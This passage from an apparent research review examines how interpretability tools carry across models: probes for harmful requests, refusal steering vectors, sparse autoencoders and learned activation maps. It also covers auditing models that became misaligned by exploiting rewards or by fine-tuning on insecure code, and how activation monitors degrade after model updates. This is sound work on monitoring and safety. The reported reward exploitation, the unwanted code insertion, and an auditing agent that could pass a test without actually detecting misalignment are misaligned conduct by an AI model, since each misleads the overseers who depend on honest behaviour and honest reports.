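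Audits of these models also show that a tool can succeed for the wrong reason. Minder and colleagues included six of them, and in three the agent could detect harmful training data or odd behaviour from the δ readings alone. In the model trained on financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". These words reveal the subject of the training data, and an agent could pass by naming that subject without noticing that the model had become generally misaligned. There might be no such clue in a model that became misaligned after learning to exploit its rewards in reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. To test whether a tool detects misalignment itself, researchers could give credit only for finding the general misalignment, and include control models trained on good advice about the same subjects.

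## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

A team that has built a probe or a steering vector on a proxy may want to use the tool itself on the target. It could apply the tool unchanged, which is direct reuse. It could fit a map that translates between the two models' residual streams and carry the tool across. Or it could refit the tool on the target's own activations, which is the safest option but usually requires new labelled data. If the probe has weights p and the target's activation is h′, the three scores are

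pᵀh′ (direct reuse), pᵀM(h′) (learned map M), and p′ᵀh′ (refitted weights p′).

Most tests of direct reuse move a probe or steering vector between a retrofitted model and its source, because the retrofit usually starts with the source's internal coordinates. These tests provide little evidence about moving one from a retrofit to a separately trained native model.

### Reusing a probe unchanged

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then ran each probe unchanged on two successors of its base model, one a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the other the developer's own chat model. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing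 a computer process. A second test used prompts from OR-Bench.

| Successor | Rotation of the harmfulness direction | Change in AUROC, XSTest | Change in AUROC, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from R1 | 31° to 35° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Chat model | 17° to 34° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models, although the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated considerably. If the activations for the two kinds of prompt formed equal round clouds, a rotation by an angle θ would leave the old probe with cos θ of the separation available in the new model, or 87% for 30°. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, more than their angles predicted in all four cases. A probe's score depends only on the part of the activation along its weights, so any rotation at right angles to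 them has no effect. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor substitute for testing the probe.

AUROC also hides a problem with the threshold, as in the invented example where all of a probe's scores shift. On the base models, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%. An operator could keep the probes' weights but would have to set a new threshold.

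Some of what the probes detect can be predicted from the text of the prompt alone. On OR-Bench, a classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes on the base models. Information that is easy to read from the text should still be detectable after almost any retrofit, because both models receive the same text. A probe for something less visible in the prompt might not transfer as well.

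A broader test was less encouraging. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of probe on two chat models and ran them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. After quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 2% of cases. It fell by that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, and in 54% when the adapter was trained on a quantised model. Merging an adapter into the weights made almost no difference.

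These adapters change a model much less than distillation from R1 does, yet they did more damage. Much of the difference is probably due to which properties were probed. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for private information had large drops, compared with only 8% of those that separated harmful XSTest prompts from their harmless counterparts. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, so the two studies agree where they overlap most. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan used six fixed layers, some of which may have been less suitable.

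The information usually survived the update. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that uses prompts without labels to fit a map from the updated model's activations back to the original's. In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the loss, but recovery was often close to complete. For private information, the repaired probes reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

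### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders take far more compute to train than probes, so reusing them would save more. Researchers first tested this in 2024 by inserting an autoencoder trained on a base model into the corresponding chat model. According to Tsatsos, an autoencoder from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. The exception was the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly, probably because the weights of the two versions differ unusually much.

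*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss more carefully in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using the share of variance in the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. On the base model, switching from web text to chat conversations increased this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar text rather than the change of model. The reused autoencoders did about 9% worse than autoencoders trained on the chat models. That figure may be too low, because the chat autoencoders had a quarter as much training data.

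A feature's role can change even when the reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues looked at tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed substantially, which were 13% to 17% of all tokens in typical models. On these tokens, the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. They call this feature drift, meaning that the same features remain useful but fine-tuning changes when they are active.

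In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues found the 64 features from the base model's autoencoder whose activity increased most on harmful prompts, and combined them to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Adding this combination to the activations made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. They then repeated the procedure with the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts in the base model. Only five features were on both lists, and the second combination caused refusals less than 5% of the time. The base model's autoencoder could therefore still be used to induce refusal in the chat model, but someone who had labelled its features by studying the base model would have missed most of those that contribute to refusal in the chat model.

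Similar reuse works in at least one converted model. In their study of diffusion models, Wang and colleagues inserted autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream 7B into its instruction-tuned version. At every depth tested except the deepest layer, the transferred autoencoders did almost exactly as well as those trained on the instruction-tuned version. The study did not test reuse across the conversion from Qwen2.5 to Dream. An autoencoder from Qwen2.5 might work on Dream, since their layers behave so similarly, but someone would have to test it.

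### Maps between separately trained models

Probes and steering vectors can't be reused directly between models trained from different random weights, but mapping one model's activations to the other's can still work if the models represent similar things in different coordinates. To fit the map, researchers run both models on the same texts, record an activation from each, and find the linear function that best predicts one model's activations from the other's.

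Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. A probe carried from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that change the language of the answer, carried between two Gemma models, worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

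Whole autoencoders transferred less well. An autoencoder carried from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because, if the smaller model's activations have d dimensions, the carried autoencoder can detect and write features in at most d dimensions of the larger model's space. Still, in the Pythia pair, starting from a carried autoencoder reduced the computation needed to train a good one by 30% to 50%, even after counting the computation needed to fit the map.

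The largest test so far is Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They used 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair they fitted a ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients. If the rows of X and Y are the centred activations of the source and target on the same prompts, the map is

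W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

None of the prompts had labels. The tool was a refusal direction δ, the average activation on 128 harmful prompts minus the average on 128 harmless ones in the source. The carried version is δW, rescaled to a standard length. Armstrong and colleagues added it to the target's activations and counted how many harmless requests the target then refused. They compared this with the target's own refusal direction using

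recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀),

where E is the refusal rate with each direction and E₀ is the rate with none. If a target normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, 62% with its own direction and 32% with the carried one, recovery is 30/60, or 50%. Mistral-7B rarely refused anything, so it served only as a source, which left 100 pairs.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Average coverage score | Recovery |
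|---|---|---|
| 600 school mathematics problems | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 512 harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 0.97 | 102% |
| Ordinary questions, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 0.995 | 102% |

Random directions recovered about 1%, so the effect depends on carrying the right direction. A recovery of 102% means the carried direction caused slightly more refusals than the target model's own direction at the strength the researchers chose. Over a full range of strengths, recovery was 95%. With the harmful prompts included, recovery was 102% both within and between model families. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama worked almost perfectly in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

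### What the coverage score measures

The choice of prompts matters because a regression can only learn about directions in which its training data vary. Let s be the total squared variation of the training prompts along some direction of the source's activation space. (The directions here are the principal axes of the training data.) Ridge regression in effect multiplies the tool's component along that direction by

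s / (s + λ).

This shrinking factor is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and 0 where they do not vary. The coverage score c is the tool's length after shrinking, divided by its original length.

Suppose the source model's activations have only two dimensions. The first reflects how mathematical a prompt is, and the second reflects how harmful it is. The refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 1. The target model uses the same coordinates, so a perfect map would leave the direction unchanged.

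| Prompts used to fit the map | Variation (s₁, s₂) | Carried direction before rescaling | c | Error in angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 99, 0 | (0.594, 0) | 0.59 | 53° |
| Ordinary questions | 99, 1 | (0.594, 0.4) | 0.72 | 19° |
| Some harmful prompts added | 99, 9 | (0.594, 0.72) | 0.93 | 3° |

The mathematics problems are all equally harmless, so the map fitted on them loses the harmfulness component completely. After rescaling, the remaining direction represents mathematics and would hardly make a model refuse anything. Adding a few harmful prompts to the fitting data restores most of the missing component.

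Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the target's activations are a linear function of the source's plus noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The bound can be loose. In the last row of the example κ is 1, and the bound allows an error of 21° when the actual error is 3°.

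In the experiments, refusal directions with a coverage score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score is useful because a team can calculate it without labels from the target. But it depends almost entirely on the source and the prompts, so a team can't use it to tell whether a particular target resembles the source. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the score had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs (−0.05).

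A second measure does depend on the pair. The researchers replaced an activation in the target with the map's prediction and measured how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. Choosing the source that produced the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

### How much the carried direction shows

The 102% figure is weaker evidence of a shared refusal mechanism than it might seem. When the map's training data include harmful and harmless prompts, the regression is fitted to the way the target separates them. If the source also separates them, the map will tend to turn the difference between the two groups in the source into the difference between them in the target, even if the models have little else in common.

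Mistral-7B illustrates this, because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts. With 16 prompts of each kind in the map's data, 97% of 500 runs recovered at least 80% of the effect. Mistral-7B was the source in a tenth of those runs, so most of its runs must have succeeded too. A helpful control would use a simple text encoder, which has no refusal behaviour, as the source. If its direction carried over equally well, the source's refusal mechanism would be irrelevant.

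The 54% from ordinary questions is probably better evidence that the models correspond, because the researchers did not add harmful prompts to that map's training data. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that carrying over a refusal direction saves no labelling, since a direction built in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovers 97%.

Carrying a probe over is more useful when labels are hard to get. Armstrong and colleagues also carried a sentiment probe, using a map fitted to data that included ten unlabelled film reviews. The carried probe was 3.6 percentage points less accurate than the target model's own probe, while a probe built in the target from ten labelled reviews was 12.7 points less accurate. With 50 reviews, the two approaches did equally well.

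They also carried over a direction that picks out the correct answer to science questions. Recovery rose from 16% to 88% when the map's data included unlabelled candidate answers. The choice of source model mattered more for this direction than for refusal. The two smallest sources, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered between −25% and 89% depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. A team that uses a very small proxy to save money could therefore have a poor source.

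### A map that carried nothing specific

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) also used ridge regression but found much less transfer. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into answers unrelated to programming. For each model, Syed computed the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original versions, and tested whether subtracting it removed the unwanted code.

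Within a model, this reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51 out of 115, and random directions did far less in three of the four models. Six of the twelve directions carried between models also reduced the count substantially, by 13 to 46. But for each of these six, random directions or directions at right angles to the carried one worked about as well, so the carried direction had disturbed the target model without transferring anything specific to the misbehaviour.

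Several differences from the refusal experiment could explain this. Syed fitted each map on 115 prompts instead of thousands, and used the final layer of every model, where states are closely tied to that model's next-token prediction. The tests also differed in difficulty, since many kinds of disturbance could stop a model from inserting code, but few would make it politely refuse a harmless request. Syed's result is a good reason to require random controls, particularly when success means a behaviour goes away.

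### Similarity before and after the decision layers

Usama and Chang are more pessimistic about carrying findings between models. They recorded activations from 14 models on 800 reasoning problems and compared every pair using the same similarity index on which untrained models scored 0.864. They split each model's layers at the first one where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that findings about how models process their input should generalise, but findings about reasoning in later layers probably will not.

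They also switched off individual attention heads in six small models. In four models that they classify as using multi-head attention, where each head has its own keys and values, switching off the most important head changed 43% to 63% of answers. In two that use grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, it changed 20%. This contrast is shaky because each figure is the maximum over many heads on only 30 problems, and the classification looks wrong for the Qwen2.5 models, which are generally known to use grouped-query attention. Individual heads could still plausibly matter to different degrees in different designs.

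Most of the apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two groups measured different things. The similarity index compares whole activations, which have thousands of dimensions, while a refusal direction is a single dimension. At half depth, the maps fitted on ordinary questions explained only 47% of the variance in the target model's activations, yet maps of the same kind transferred more than half of the refusal effect. Two models can therefore differ in most respects and still share a usable direction. A shared direction also doesn't imply that the same attention heads produce it in both models. Of the five kinds of finding, Armstrong and colleagues have evidence about representations and about one simple kind of mechanism, but they did not test circuits or sparse autoencoders.

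The two groups disagree about the later layers. Usama and Chang found that similarity fell to 0.274, but Armstrong and colleagues, using the same index, found 0.84 at half depth and 0.76 at the final block. Usama and Chang also report an average of 0.917 for deep layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with their main result. The two groups' results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length before fitting their maps, which limits the influence of a few very large activations. The groups also used different prompts.

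The transferred probes and steering vectors give some further evidence. The sentiment and correctness probes came from three-quarters of the way through each model and transferred well. Refusal steering also transferred well to Qwen2.5-72B, the only target steered at that depth. Repeating the refusal test on both sides of Usama and Chang's dividing layer would address the question more directly.

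### From these pairs to retrofits and native models

Armstrong and colleagues drew their 110 pairs from 11 conventional chat models, none of which uses diffusion, a mixture of experts or linear attention. They did not choose the pairs to compare retrofitted models with native ones, so applying their result to such a comparison is an inference.

The inference has some support, because if separately trained models from different companies correspond well enough for a map to work, a retrofit and a native model with the same architecture might well do so too. Shared ancestry also seems to help only a little. Armstrong and colleagues carried a truthfulness probe from a base model to several chat models. When they built the map from ordinary questions, recovery was 85% in the base model's own chat version and 72% in other chat models. When they included relevant prompts, it was 99% and 97%. They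 used only one random seed for these comparisons.

Architecture is the bigger uncertainty. The natural experiment for the team with Dream 7B would be to transfer that model's refusal direction to LLaDA. The team would first have to decide which states correspond, because Dream has a one-position shift and the two models have different layer profiles. It could fit maps between states at several layers and positions, then keep the pair whose map best predicts activations on new prompts.

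If the map worked, the team would know only that this tool works on this target. The team would still have to test other tools, since even the ranking of training methods by how well they hide a quirk changed between OLMo and Gemma.

### What access a map needs

All three approaches require the target's activations whenever the tool runs. They differ in what the team needs beforehand.

| Approach | Needed from the target beforehand | Works between |
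|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | Nothing, apart from data to check the threshold | A source model and its retrofits |
| Learned map | Activations on unlabelled prompts, including some from the relevant region | Potentially any two models that can read the same prompts |
| Refitting | Activations on labelled examples | Any model |

A learned map therefore doesn't help with a closed model that returns only text. The developer of such a model could fit the map for an outside team. The team would send its prompts, its proxy's activations on them and the probe, and the developer could return just the probe's scores. But a developer willing to do that could often refit the probe on its own model instead. Armstrong and colleagues also note that anyone with access to a target's activations can find its refusal direction directly.

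A map is most useful for a property that is hard to label in the target, such as deception, but these properties also make a map hardest to fit. A harmful request is harmful for either model, so the same prompt gives a matching pair of activations. Deception depends on what the model does, and a prompt that leads the proxy to deceive may get an honest answer from the target. The team could give both models the same deceptive answer as input, but processing a deceptive answer may not produce the same internal state as generating one. A map fitted on such pairs could have a high coverage score even if the transferred probe detects something other than deception.
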